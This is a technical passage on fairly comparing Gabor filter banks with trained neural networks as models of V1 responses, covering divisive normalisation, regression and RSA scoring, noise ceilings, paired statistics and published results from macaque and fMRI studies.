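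Filter size causes a related problem. The Gabor formula in the previous section gives every envelope a peak of 1, so a filter twice as wide and twice as long has a drive about four times larger, because it sums over four times the area. At n = 2, it contributes about 16 times as much to the pool. Coarse filters would then largely determine the normalisation of fine ones. This imbalance disappears if each filter is scaled so that its preferred grating at full contrast gives a drive of 1.

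The simplest pool covers all orientations at one position and one scale, which is enough to produce saturation and cross-orientation inhibition. If the pool also covers other scales, coarse stripes can suppress the response to fine ones. Extending the pool over space adds surround suppression. The modeller should set the pool's radius in degrees of visual angle, as with the filters.

The modeller also has to normalise before averaging over positions, because reversing the order changes the result. Suppose a grid cell contains two positions, one blank and one with a contrast of 0.8. Normalising and then averaging gives 0.47, whereas averaging the squared drives before normalising gives 0.89.

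V1 probably does not have the uniform normalisation pool that the classical model assumes. Fang, Bloem and colleagues (2023), in *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3*, showed people straight gratings and "snakes", patterns of curved contours, during fMRI. The classical model failed to account for the relative responses to the two. A surround pool weighted towards similar orientations suppresses responses to gratings more strongly, because a grating has the same orientation in the surround as in the centre, while the orientations in a snake pattern vary more.

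Tuned weights also change the effect of a mask. In the worked example, halving the horizontal filter's weight raises the masked response at a contrast of 0.2 from 0.17 to 0.25. But a single set of weights is unlikely to suit every cell. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports that the scale, tuning and timing of normalisation differ between layers of V1.

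On fMRI data, strong normalisation can make the features worse, because a small σ removes the contrast energy that the V1 signal follows. Keeping a map of local contrast alongside the normalised features can remedy this, since the regression can then use both.

Gratings are a good test of the finished stage, as they were for the filters. The response should level off as contrast increases, and it should fall when the modeller adds an orthogonal mask. If the normalisation pool extends over space, the response should also fall when the grating extends beyond the filter.

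### When fitting produces a learned model

The bank stays fixed if n, σ and the weights, like the filters, come from theory or published measurements. Trying a few values of σ and keeping the one that performs best on the validation images is a small amount of fitting, comparable to choosing the best layer of a network. This is acceptable if the evaluation allows a similar choice for the network.

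If the modeller fits the whole normalisation pool to the recordings used in the comparison, the bank becomes a learned model, even if its filters are still Gabor functions. With 32 filters, a full table of weights has 1,024 entries, and each filter can also have its own exponent and constant. The fitted bank can show how well a normalisation model can fit V1, but not what earlier knowledge of V1 predicts. Training the pool on object recognition also produces a learned model, because the features then depend on the task.

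Like filters chosen by a search, a fitted normalisation pool counts as fixed only on recordings that were not used to fit it. The modeller should also report a version with a uniform pool, because the difference between the two scores shows how much the baseline gained from fitting.

### Batch and layer normalisation

Most trained networks already contain normalisation steps, but the common ones differ from divisive normalisation. Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over a batch of training images. After training, the network normally uses stored averages instead, so it rescales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts. This step therefore does not make a channel's response to a grating saturate, and it does not let a mask suppress that response, because no other channel enters the calculation.

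Standardising each feature before a regression is also separate from divisive normalisation, because it rescales the feature without making one filter's response depend on another's. Rescaling the recorded brain responses is another separate step, with its own effects on the scores.

Layer normalisation is closer to the V1 equation. It uses the mean and standard deviation of many channels in response to the same image, so strong activity in one channel reduces the others. However, it also subtracts the mean and, after dividing, applies a learned scale and offset to each feature. The constant in its denominator is tiny and only prevents division by zero, so doubling every input leaves the output almost unchanged unless the inputs are close to zero. In the worked example, layer normalisation would give nearly the same result for gratings of contrast 0.1 and 0.8, whereas the V1 equation with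 σ = 0.2 gives responses of 0.20 and 0.94.

The original AlexNet had a third kind, local response normalisation, which divides each channel's response by a power of the sum of a constant and the squared responses of neighbouring channels. This is a form of divisive normalisation. Some widely used versions of AlexNet omit it. Before attributing a gap between a network and a Gabor bank to normalisation, a modeller has to check which of these steps the network contains.

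### What normalisation adds to V1 scores

*Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (Burg, Cadena and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct early test. Burg and colleagues used Cadena and colleagues' earlier recordings of 166 macaque V1 neurons. Their model learned 32 small filters from the neurons' responses, rectified the outputs, normalised them across filters at each position and combined them into a prediction for each neuron. The final weights could not produce suppression because they could not be negative. Burg and colleagues also trained a version without normalisation, one with a uniform normalisation pool and a three-layer convolutional network. They averaged the ten best training runs of each model.

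| Model | Share of explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Learned filters without normalisation | 46.6% |
| Learned filters with a uniform pool | 48.9% |
| Learned filters with a learned pool | 49.6% |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 52.3% |

Normalisation closed about half of the gap between the simplest model and the network, and the uniform pool accounted for 2.3 points of the 3.0-percentage-point gain. A fixed baseline with a uniform pool therefore probably loses little by not fitting the weights. The exact gain may not carry over to a Gabor bank, because all four models learned their filters from V1 data and could adapt them to the rest of the model.

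Two models can score within a few points of each other on natural images and still respond very differently to a simple test pattern. Burg and colleagues found each model neuron's best Gabor pattern and overlaid the same pattern rotated by 90°. About half of the neurons lost at least 10% of their response at some combination of contrasts with the learned pool, compared with almost none without normalisation.

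The learned pool also gave more weight to filters with similar orientations. Filters within 45° of a given filter's orientation contributed 1.5 times as much to its normalisation as the rest, and the closest group contributed 2.3 times as much as the orthogonal one. The average exponent was 1.61, so doubling a filter's drive roughly triples its share of the response. With the common exponent of 2, the share would quadruple.

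Widening the normalisation pool over space did not improve the predictions, and pools wider than 0.77° made them significantly worse. However, these recordings could not test surround suppression properly, because the images covered only about 1°, faded out completely by 2°, and each appeared only briefly. The result therefore does not justify leaving out a spatial pool when the images fill a large part of the visual field.

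Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, instead added normalisation to ResNet-50, a 50-layer object-recognition network, and trained it on photographs 64 pixels wide. They scored its early layers on Brain-Score, a public set of tests for comparing vision models with the brain. Brain-Score's V1 score is the average of a predictivity score and a property score. Predictivity measures how well an encoding model predicts recorded V1 responses. The property score compares the distributions of 22 measured properties, such as preferred spatial frequency, in the model and in macaque V1.

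Their "tuned normalisation" divides each channel by 1 plus a weighted sum of all channels at the same position, with an exponent of 1. The weights follow a Gaussian centred on the channel halfway round the list, and training on object recognition sets its width. They intended each channel to receive most of its suppression from a very different one, but Burg and colleagues found the strongest suppression between similar filters. A channel's place in the list is also unrelated to what it responds to, unless training happens to arrange the channels in a useful order.

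| ResNet-50 version | Predictivity | Property score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.295 | 0.805 | 0.550 |
| With tuned normalisation | 0.274 | 0.820 | 0.547 |
| With a learned pool over space and channels | 0.271 | 0.815 | 0.543 |

Both kinds of normalisation lowered predictivity. Tuned normalisation lowered it by 0.021, several times the variation between the three training runs. The property score rose by 0.015, only slightly more than that variation, so the rise is weaker evidence. Normalisation looked more useful alongside other changes. Pogoncheff and colleagues combined it with centre-surround filters, separate filters at each position and finer sampling near the centre of gaze, and reached an average of 0.605. Removing tuned normalisation lowered the average by at most 0.013, but they report no variation between runs for these combinations.

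A more recent test applies normalisation before the V1 stage. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, built a fixed model of the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay between the retina and V1. They placed it in front of the VOneBlock, the randomly sampled Gabor bank from the previous section, which has no normalisation of its own. The new block processes an image in four steps:

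1. It subtracts the image's mean brightness from each pixel and divides by that mean, so that the result depends on relative brightness.
2. It applies centre-surround filters, each the difference of a narrow and a wide Gaussian. Three channels compare colours, as parvocellular cells do, and one responds to brightness, as magnocellular cells do.
3. It divides each filter output by an estimate of contrast in the surrounding area, using a constant plus the square root of the locally averaged squared output, all raised to a power.
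4. It adds noise to imitate the variability of subcortical neurons.

Piper and colleagues chose the filter and normalisation constants with an automated search that matched six published properties of LGN cells, such as receptive-field centre size. They used neither V1 recordings nor the object-recognition task, so the front end counts as a fixed model. Some constants ended at the edge of the search range, including the parvocellular σ at its upper limit of 1.0, so better matches may lie outside that range.

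They then trained a ResNet-50 behind the front end and used Brain-Score to test the output of the V1 stage.

| Model | Predictivity | Property score | Surround modulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.271 | 0.637 | 0.389 |
| VOneBlock | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.373 |
| VOneBlock with the subcortical front end | 0.364 | 0.826 | 0.614 |
| The same without contrast normalisation | 0.374 | 0.768 | 0.370 |

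The front end raised the property score by 0.072, and most of that gain disappeared without contrast normalisation. The clearest change was in surround modulation, the part of the score that measures how a cell's response falls as a grating grows. The match to V1 on surround modulation rose from 0.373 to 0.614 with the front end and fell back to 0.370 without normalisation. Removing the magnocellular channel lowered it almost as much, to 0.393. That channel has a much smaller constant, 0.19, so its normalisation takes effect at lower contrasts.

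The comparison does not test contrast normalisation alone. Training became unstable without it, so Piper and colleagues also changed the brightness step to ignore very dark pixels when computing the mean. Their property scores also cannot be compared with those of Pogoncheff and colleagues, because the two studies trained on different image sizes and read the V1 responses from different stages of the network. An unmodified ResNet-50 scored 0.805 in Pogoncheff and colleagues' study and 0.637 in Piper and colleagues'.

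Contrast normalisation again did not improve predictivity, which was 0.364 with it and 0.374 without it. The predictivity test uses 102 V1 neurons and 450 images of textures and noise, each 4° wide, whereas surround modulation is measured with gratings of different sizes. Normalisation can therefore make a baseline much more like V1 in one respect without improving its predictions for a given set of images. Results from human fMRI are more favourable. Normalised Gabor filters were the best of the seven classical baselines that Mehta and colleagues tested on LAION-fMRI subjects not used in their search.

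## Running a fair comparison against brain recordings

The finished Gabor bank and the network layer each produce a table of features for the same images. The comparison is fair if every step from table to final score is the same for both, and the researcher had equal freedom to tune each one.

### Images, layers and features

Both models should receive the same part of each image, covering the same number of degrees, with the same mask and colours. Their inputs may differ in pixel dimensions, since many networks expect a particular size. Enlarging an image adds no detail, so a network given enlarged 32-pixel images lacks fine texture that a bank can extract from the originals. Leutenegger created a control for this by shrinking photographs to 32 pixels and enlarging them to 224. Running the bank on images treated this way shows whether its score depends on detail that the network never received.

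The researcher then has to choose a network layer, using data that are not used in the final score. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 image and video networks with fMRI recordings from ten people watching three-second videos. They tested up to 15 layers per network and, for each brain area, picked the layer with the best average score on the training videos. They then used that layer for every subject and reported its score on 102 other videos. The designers of the VOneBlock chose each network's V1 layer on 135 images and scored it on the remaining 315.

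Choosing the layer on the test images inflates the network's score. Suppose 15 layers are equally good and their measured scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest measured score will exceed the true score by about 0.017 on average. The inflation is usually smaller because real layers resemble one another, but a Gabor bank with only one version gets none. If the bank has several versions, with different grids or normalisation constants, the researcher should choose among them on the same data used to choose the layer.

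Feature counts can also differ greatly. Cadena and colleagues fitted 25,600 weights per neuron for their best VGG-19 layer and 5,544 for their Gabor bank. Averaging both models' maps over the same grid of positions gives them equal spatial detail, although the number of channels may still differ. Höfling and colleagues reduced every layer to 5,919 features by random projection, in which each new feature is a random weighted sum of the old ones. This roughly preserves the distances between images, but it mixes the units, so it is unsuitable for any score that compares single units. Equal counts do not guarantee equal flexibility, because many features may be near copies of one another.

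Both models need to be scored on the same voxels or neurons, and the choice should not depend on how well either model predicts them. Keeping only the voxels that a network predicts well would favour the network. Leutenegger selected voxels by how reliably they responded to 100 separate images that the subjects saw 12 times each.

### Ridge regression and partial least squares

An encoding model predicts one voxel or neuron at a time. Let X be the table of features, with one row per image, and let y be the list of responses to those images. Ordinary regression looks for weights b that make Xb as close to y as possible. With more features than images, it can fit the training responses perfectly and still fail on new images. Ridge regression therefore penalises large weights:

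b = argmin ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

The double bars with a square stand for a sum of squares, and the penalty λ sets how strongly the weights shrink towards zero.

The penalty on the weights can matter more than the choice of model. Cadena and colleagues used a penalty that mainly pushes weights to exactly zero. With it, their VGG-19 features predicted 52% of the explainable variance. Without any penalty, the same features predicted 33%, less than the Gabor bank did.

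The penalty λ should be chosen separately for each model, from the same wide range of candidates, because a bank with 32 features and a layer with 25,600 will usually need very different values. The researcher should check that neither chosen value is at the edge of the range.

Partial least squares (PLS) limits the number of feature combinations instead of the size of the weights. After centring X and y, it forms the combination that varies most closely with the response:

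w₁ = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖, t₁ = Xw₁

It then removes t₁ from the features, finds the next combination in the same way, and continues until it has K of them. The prediction is ŷ = c₁t₁ + … + c_K t_K, with the coefficients c fitted by ordinary regression. The V1 predictivity scores for the VOneBlock use K = 25 for every model. A fixed K may suit some models better than others, since one might need five combinations and another sixty.

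### Nested cross-validation and the held-out score

Nested cross-validation keeps the choice of penalty separate from the test. In Leutenegger's version, with 720 images, it works as follows:

1. Divide the images into eight outer folds of 90 and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the other 630 into five inner folds. Fit each candidate penalty on 504 images and measure its error on the remaining 126, using each inner fold once for this test.
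3. Take the penalty with the lowest average error, refit on all 630 images and predict the responses to the 90.
4. Repeat for the other outer folds, until every image has a prediction from a model that was not fitted to it.

Leutenegger tried 29 penalties between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁸ and chose one for each voxel and outer fold. Any other choice made from the brain data, such as the layer or the grid size, also belongs in step 2. The means and standard deviations for standardising the features should come from the training images alone. If the subjects saw an image several times, all its repeats have to stay in the same fold.

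Step 2 uses squared error to choose λ, even if the final score is a correlation. λ mostly shrinks the predictions, and a correlation does not change when all the predictions shrink by the same factor. In Leutenegger's simulations, choosing λ by correlation often selected the smallest available value, regardless of signal strength. Choosing by squared error never did so for voxels with a reliable response.

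The two usual scores are the correlation r between predicted and recorded responses and the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean response. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse. R² penalises predictions that are the wrong size, but r does not, so a table should not mix the two.

Ridge predictions depend on the features only through XXᵀ, the table of dot products between the feature vectors of each pair of images. Rotating the features replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units but leaves this table unchanged. A Gabor bank and a rotated copy of it therefore get the same score under ridge, and also under PLS, unless the researcher standardises the features after rotating them. Multiplying all the features by the same constant doesn't change either score, provided that the penalty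 search in ridge covers the new scale.

Regression can give useful filters more weight, so it favours a large bank that contains the right filters, even in the wrong proportions. However, ridge and PLS both rely most on the directions in which the features vary strongly. If coarse filters have much larger outputs than fine ones, the fine ones contribute little unless the researcher standardises the outputs. PLS with few components probably most favours a compact baseline whose few main patterns of variation already track the response.

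### RSA and one-to-one matching

RSA needs a measure of how differently a system responds to two images. Let xᵢ be the pattern of responses across all units to image i. A common choice is the correlation distance

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The score is usually a rank correlation between the model's distances and the brain's, over all pairs of different images:

RSA = ρ(D_model, D_brain)

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* computes this correlation separately for each subject and then averages the results. If a model predicts many tied distances, as a table of object categories does, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* recommends Kendall's τ_A, because the usual rank correlations can favour such a model over the true one.

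The 720 images give 258,840 pairs. Leutenegger kept only the 210,205 pairs whose images appeared in different scanning runs for every subject, because responses recorded in the same run share noise that makes them look alike.

Correlation distance does not work for baselines with very few features. With two features, such as luminance and contrast, the correlation between two patterns is always 1 or −1, so the distance can only be 0 or 2. Euclidean distance avoids this problem and also works for a single feature.

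RSA results don't depend on which unit is which or on the overall scale of the responses. Rotating the responses also leaves the results exactly the same with Euclidean distance, but only approximately the same with correlation distance, because correlation distance subtracts each pattern's average across units and a rotation can change that average.

RSA cannot reweight the features, so the composition of the bank matters much more than in regression. In the Gabor wavelet pyramid, for example, the many fine filters tend to dominate the distances if all features have similar variance. A baseline therefore has an advantage under RSA if its filters are already in the right proportions, as in a bank sampled from V1 measurements. A very simple baseline can also do well if it captures whatever dominates the distances between brain responses.

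One-to-one matching asks whether single units resemble single neurons. Let uᵢ be the responses of unit i to all the images and vⱼ those of neuron j. If there are N of each, the score is the average correlation under the best pairing π:

s = max over π of (1/N) Σᵢ r(uᵢ, v_π(i))

The numbers are rarely equal. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, solve this by letting a unit divide its match among several neurons:

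s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ r(uᵢ, vⱼ)

The entries of P cannot be negative. Each row sums to 1 divided by the number of units, and each column sums to 1 divided by the number of neurons, so all units have equal weight, as do all neurons.

The simpler approach of pairing each neuron with its most similar unit and ignoring the rest favours larger models. Khosla and Williams give an example in which two three-unit networks have nothing in common and a third network contains copies of all six units. The simpler approach gives the third network a perfect score against each of the others, whereas soft matching gives it 50%. The simpler approach would give a huge filter bank the same false advantage.

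Khosla and Williams also applied a random rotation to the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer. Many of the original filters look like Gabor filters, but the rotated ones show hardly any sign of edge detection. Measures that ignore rotation treat the two sets as equivalent, but soft matching distinguishes them.

Matching ignores only the order of the units and, because it uses correlations, the scale and offset of each one. A filter bank scores higher if its individual filters behave like individual neurons, and lower if some filters have no counterpart in the recordings. Scores on fMRI data are harder to interpret, because a filter averaged over an area may match a voxel better than a realistic model of one cell does.

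| Score | What it ignores | Baseline it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Rotation, overall scale, unit identity | A large bank that contains the right filters in any proportion |
| PLS | The same | A bank whose main patterns of variation follow the response |
| RSA | Rotation (exactly or nearly), overall scale, unit identity | A bank with the right mix of filters |
| One-to-one or soft matching | Order of units, scale and offset of each unit | A bank whose single filters resemble single neurons |

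A network that scores higher than the Gabor bank on ridge regression but lower on unit-to-neuron matching may contain the information needed to predict the recordings, but in units that do not individually resemble neurons. Reporting one regression score and one matching score is therefore more informative than reporting ridge and PLS, which are both regression methods.

### Correcting for noise

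Repeated presentations of the same image show how much of a response is noise. Cadena and colleagues estimate the noise variance σ²_noise by taking the variance across repeats of each image and averaging it over images. Their score is the fraction of explainable variance explained:

FEV = 1 − (MSE − σ²_noise) / (Var[y] − σ²_noise)

MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions. The formula removes the noise from both the error and the total variance. Rearranging it gives R² divided by the ceiling, where the ceiling is the share of the variance that is not noise:

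FEV = R² / C, with C = (Var[y] − σ²_noise) / Var[y]

Suppose a baseline has an R² of 0.30, a network has 0.36, and the ceiling is 0.50. Dividing by the ceiling gives corrected scores of 0.60 and 0.72.

Noise-ceiling correction preserves the ranking of models within a voxel, but it can change their ranking on the average over voxels, because dividing by a very low ceiling gives a noisy voxel a large influence. The remedy is to exclude unreliable voxels in advance and report the uncorrected scores as well.

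The ceiling has to match the data being predicted. In Cadena and colleagues' 166 neurons, the image explained 28.5% of the variance of single responses on average. For a neuron at that level, averaging four repeats divides the noise variance by four and raises the ceiling to 61%. Dividing a score for averaged responses by the single-response ceiling would make the normalised score more than twice as high as it should be.

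Correlations need a different correction. The reliability of the averaged data comes from correlating two halves of the repeats and applying the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which adjusts for each half having only half the data. The highest expected correlation for a noise-free model is the square root of this reliability. For a voxel at Leutenegger's reliability threshold of 0.2, that ceiling is about 0.45.

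RSA studies usually estimate the noise ceiling from how well participants' data agree. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* correlates each participant's distance table with the average of the other participants' tables to get the lower estimate. For the upper estimate, the average also includes that participant's own table. Differences between people, as well as noise, reduce the lower estimate, so a good model can exceed it.

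Regression from one brain to another is also a useful point of comparison, but not a true ceiling. Höfling and colleagues predicted each subject's responses from the average of the other nine, and their best networks equalled or exceeded this reference in most areas. This does not mean the networks are better models of a brain than other brains are, because recordings from other people are noisy predictors, whereas a network's features contain no measurement noise.

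### The paired difference

The comparison uses the difference between the two models' scores for the same subject and images. In another invented example, a baseline scores 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 in three subjects and a network scores 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44. The subjects differ so much that separate confidence intervals for the two averages would overlap almost completely, yet the network scores 0.02 to 0.04 higher in every subject.

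Höfling and colleagues count a network as equivalent to the best one if its average falls within the best network's 95% interval over subjects. By that rule, the baseline in this example would be equivalent to the network. The rule can roughly group many models, but it is too insensitive for comparing a baseline with one network.

The bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between the two models' scores. The researcher resamples the images and the subjects with replacement, then recomputes the difference using the same draw for both models. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The draws should come from the finished held-out predictions, because drawing the images before cross-validation would put copies of the same image in the training and test sets.

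The number of subjects limits what we can infer from the interval. One of Leutenegger's datasets had only three, so Leutenegger resampled only the images, and those intervals describe how the result varies with the images in these three people. A sign-flip test measures how often randomly reversing the sign of each subject's difference gives an average at least as large. The smallest p-value it can give is 1/8 with three subjects and 1/256 with eight. Cadena and colleagues used a paired test over 166 neurons, which has far more power, but the neurons came from two monkeys, so the test cannot show how much monkeys differ.

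The pairs in RSA are not independent, which *Statistical inference on representational geometries* identifies as a main obstacle to generalising to new images. Each of 720 images appears in 719 pairs, so resampling pairs as if they were separate observations would make the interval far too narrow. The researcher should resample images and rebuild the pairs. An image drawn twice forms a pair with itself that has zero distance in both tables, and Leutenegger drops such pairs. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* avoids them by drawing 90% of the images without replacement. These samples overlap so heavily that, for a simple average, the spread across them is only a third of the true standard error and needs rescaling.

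### Whether the network adds anything

A network can outscore a baseline and still fail to explain some variance that the baseline explains. Variance partitioning separates their contributions by fitting three encoding models: one on the baseline's features, one on the network's, and one on both.

In the earlier invented example, the baseline's R² was 0.30 and the network's was 0.36. Suppose that the joint model reaches 0.40.

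| Part | Calculation | R² | Divided by the ceiling of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique to the network | 0.40 − 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Unique to the baseline | 0.40 − 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Shared | 0.30 + 0.36 − 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Total | | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The network scores 0.36 and the baseline 0.30. This lead of 0.06 is the 0.10 that only the network explains minus the 0.04 that only the baseline explains. The other 0.26 of the network's score is shared with the baseline, so it gives no reason to prefer the network's account of the area.

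The unique part also depends on how good the bank is, because anything the bank leaves out, such as colour or fine position, can count as unique to the network.

Fitting feature sets jointly can prevent a wrong conclusion about what a brain area represents. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a case with two sets of features for natural movies. One set measured motion energy, the moving-image counterpart of a Gabor energy model, and the other labelled objects and actions. Fitted alone, the labels predicted activity in low-level visual areas, because certain objects tend to come with certain kinds of motion. The joint model did not use the labels in those areas.

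With m sets of features, variance partitioning needs 2ᵐ − 1 models. Two sets need three models, but a filter bank and seven network layers would need 255. For such cases, Dupré la Tour and colleagues use the product measure, which gives each set one share of the joint model's R². This takes much less computation but does not separate unique from shared variance.

### Why the joint model needs separate penalties

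On held-out images, a joint model can score below the baseline alone, even though it has more information to predict from. Leutenegger combined a trained network with the luminance-and-contrast baseline in one ridge regression. With features averaged over the whole image, the baseline alone had a correlation of 0.081 and the joint model 0.068. On a 4 × 4 grid, the scores were 0.106 and 0.090. Subtracting the baseline's score from the joint model's would suggest that the network's contribution is negative.

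The likely cause is that all the features shared one penalty. On the 4 × 4 grid, the baseline had 32 features and the network had 512. A penalty strong enough to stop the regression from fitting noise with the network's features also shrinks the weights on the baseline's 32 useful features. A weaker penalty preserves those weights but lets the regression fit noise. Leutenegger did not test separate penalties, and so draws no conclusion about how much variance the baseline and the network share.

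Other differences can create the same conflict. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* lists five reasons why feature sets need different penalties: the number of features, their units of measurement, the correlation between them, their sparsity and their predictive power.

Banded ridge regression gives each set its own:

b = argmin ‖y − X₁b₁ − X₂b₂‖² + λ₁‖b₁‖² + λ₂‖b₂‖²

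X₁ holds the baseline's features and X₂ the network's. A very large λ₂ shrinks the network's weights almost to zero, which leaves the baseline alone, and a very large λ₁ likewise leaves the network alone. The joint model can therefore match either single model, so it should score clearly below the better one only if the search over λ₁ and λ₂ is too narrow or the validation data are too noisy to choose them well.

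The method is equivalent to dividing each set of features by the square root of its penalty and then running ordinary ridge regression. A researcher with only ridge software can therefore use it by trying different relative scales for the two sets. With 29 candidate penalties per set, two sets give 841 combinations and three give 24,389. For larger problems, Dupré la Tour and colleagues use random search or gradient descent, both of which they provide in the free Python package Himalaya.

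In a test on fMRI recordings of a person watching short films, with 22 sets of features, banded ridge predicted held-out responses better than ridge with a shared penalty. It also used fewer sets. In the best-predicted voxels, the effective number of sets was mostly between 1.0 and 3.7, compared with 2.4 to 10.3 under the shared penalty.

The drawback of this selectivity is that when two feature sets carry the same information, banded ridge may use either one or both, depending on small details of the search. The Gabor features may therefore get a low weight even when they explain the voxel, because the model may use the network's features for the shared part. Researchers should judge each set's contribution by the differences in R² between the single and joint models, each with its own penalty search, and not by the weights in the joint model. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré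 la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) provides tutorials with code for fitting and testing encoding models on a public dataset.

### What to report

A reader can check a baseline only if the report states:

- the crop, the size in degrees and pixels, and the colour format of the images for each model;
- every parameter of the bank, including its output function and normalisation, with the random seed if the filters were sampled;
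- all the layers and bank versions tried, and the data used to choose between them;
- the number of features from each model, before and after pooling or projection;
- the regression method, penalty range, selection rule and folds;
- the score's formula, the rule for selecting voxels or neurons, and the score of a model with no signal;
- the noise ceiling and how it was estimated, with uncorrected scores beside the corrected ones;
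- the paired difference, its interval, and whether the interval covers images, subjects or both;
- the joint model's score, and whether the two sets of features had separate penalties.

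## What the comparisons have found in visual cortex

In V1, trained networks have sometimes scored higher than Gabor banks and sometimes lower, often by small margins. In later visual areas, networks clearly outperform fixed models. A Gabor model can still do well there compared with a specific hypothesis about what an area represents, such as the hypothesis that it represents the layout of walls and floors.

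### A narrow lead for networks in macaque V1

Cadena and colleagues showed two macaques 1,450 greyscale photographs and four synthetic textures made from each photograph, 7,250 images in all. They fitted each model on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. They scored the Gabor bank, VGG-19, a model with a single learned filter per neuron, and a three-layer network that learned its filters from the neurons' responses.

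| Model | Share of explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| One learned filter per neuron | 16.3% |
| Gabor bank | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network trained on the neurons | 49.8% |
| Best layer of VGG-19 | 51.6% |

VGG-19 scores 6.0 percentage points higher than the Gabor bank, which scores 29.3 points higher than the single learned filter. The Gabor bank therefore achieves 83% of VGG-19's improvement over that filter.

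Unequal tuning probably doesn't explain the 6-point difference. Cadena and colleagues used validation images to search over the Gabor bank's filter sizes, frequencies, orientations and aspect ratios. For VGG-19, they compared sixteen layers, five of them at three image scales. They report the layer comparison on the test images, which could slightly inflate the network's score. The VGG-19 regression also had two penalties that the Gabor regression lacked, one favouring smooth weights and one favouring few feature maps, but removing either lowered the score by only about a point.

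The Gabor bank had no divisive normalisation, which Cadena and colleagues list among the computations that the networks might be capturing. To test whether the networks' advantage was limited to one kind of neuron, they presented Gabor patches to a fitted network model of each cell and measured the model's tuning. Neither the sharpness of a cell's orientation tuning nor its place on the scale from simple to complex predicted how much the networks improved on the bank. The bank therefore probably lacks a computation that most V1 cells share, and normalisation is one such computation. Burg and colleagues gained 3.0 points on the same neurons by adding normalisation to learned filters. A gain of that size would halve the Gabor bank's deficit, though Gabor filters may not benefit equally.

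Learning the filters does not by itself beat a Gabor bank. The first layer of VGG-19 predicted only 31% of the explainable variance, and a one-layer network trained on the neurons predicted 34.5%. The 34.5% is probably too low, because Burg and colleagues later reached 46.6% with a similar design, but even that is only one percentage point above the Gabor bank.

Zhang, Lee and colleagues, in *Convolutional neural network models of V1 responses to complex patterns*, also found that a network, with one convolutional layer, outperformed every Gabor model they tested. They used calcium imaging to record 2,121 neurons in the upper layers of V1 in two macaques. Instead of photographs, the animals saw black-and-white bars, gratings, curves, corners, crosses and combinations of these. The network's advantage was largest for neurons that detected complex patterns, defined as those whose strongest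 response to any other pattern was more than twice their strongest response to a bar or grating.

In this comparison, Zhang and colleagues fitted either a single Gabor filter or a combination of simple and complex cells to each neuron, rather than using a fixed bank of filters. For the single filter, they fitted its position, size, orientation and frequency. Their simple-cell model has ten fitted parameters, and their standard network, with nine filters, has about 880. The result is good evidence that a single Gabor filter describes many V1 neurons badly. A bank of thousands of filters could do better on the same neurons, because the regression can combine filters at several orientations and positions to approximate a corner or a curve.

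### A better-tuned bank overtakes standard networks

In 2020, Dapello and colleagues compared how well the VOneBlock and 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to images of textures and noise. The VOneBlock's V1 predictivity was 0.375, higher than that of every network with standard training, including versions of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. For an ordinary ResNet-50, Piper and colleagues later measured 0.271 and Pogoncheff and colleagues 0.295, which would put the VOneBlock 0.08 to 0.10 ahead of that network.

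Three of the 30 networks were ResNet-50s with adversarial training, meaning they were trained on images with tiny alterations chosen to cause errors. These three explained more V1 variance than the other 27, and the VOneBlock's score fell in the middle of their range. Learned features can therefore match a well-tuned Gabor bank without any change to the network's architecture. Across all 30 networks, the variance explained in V1 correlated at 0.85 with accuracy on images altered in this way.

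Dapello and colleagues' ranking conflicts with Cadena and colleagues' earlier one. Dapello and colleagues attribute the difference to the filter settings, because a bank with Cadena and colleagues' settings explained only 0.296 of the variance on Dapello and colleagues' data. Even that bank would match or slightly beat an ordinary ResNet-50, so poor settings cannot be the whole explanation. Cadena and colleagues also chose their settings using validation images from their own recordings, which covered about 1° of the visual field, and those settings may transfer badly to images 4° wide. The two studies also used different neurons, regression methods and networks. Scoring the VOneBlock on Cadena and colleagues' 166 neurons would directly test whether the filter settings explain the conflict.

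### HMAX against recent networks

Networks have become much more accurate at naming objects since then. At the Vision Sciences Society meeting in May 2026, Mendki and colleagues presented a test of whether networks had also become better models of V1. They used the fMRI responses of all eight NSD subjects to 515 photographs. The models included networks that predict higher visual areas well, highly accurate convolutional networks, vision transformers (networks that relate patches of an image to one another) and models designed to imitate V1.

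The most modern networks did no better than HMAX. Mendki and colleagues report that HMAX came first under RSA and effectively tied for first in unit-to-voxel matching, but they do not report that it came first under ridge regression, their third measure. This pattern is plausible because, of the three measures, only ridge regression can reweight a large network's features.

Each model's "V1 layer" was chosen by its average score across subjects, apparently on the same 515 images. This favours models with many layers to choose from, so it probably helped the deep networks more than HMAX.

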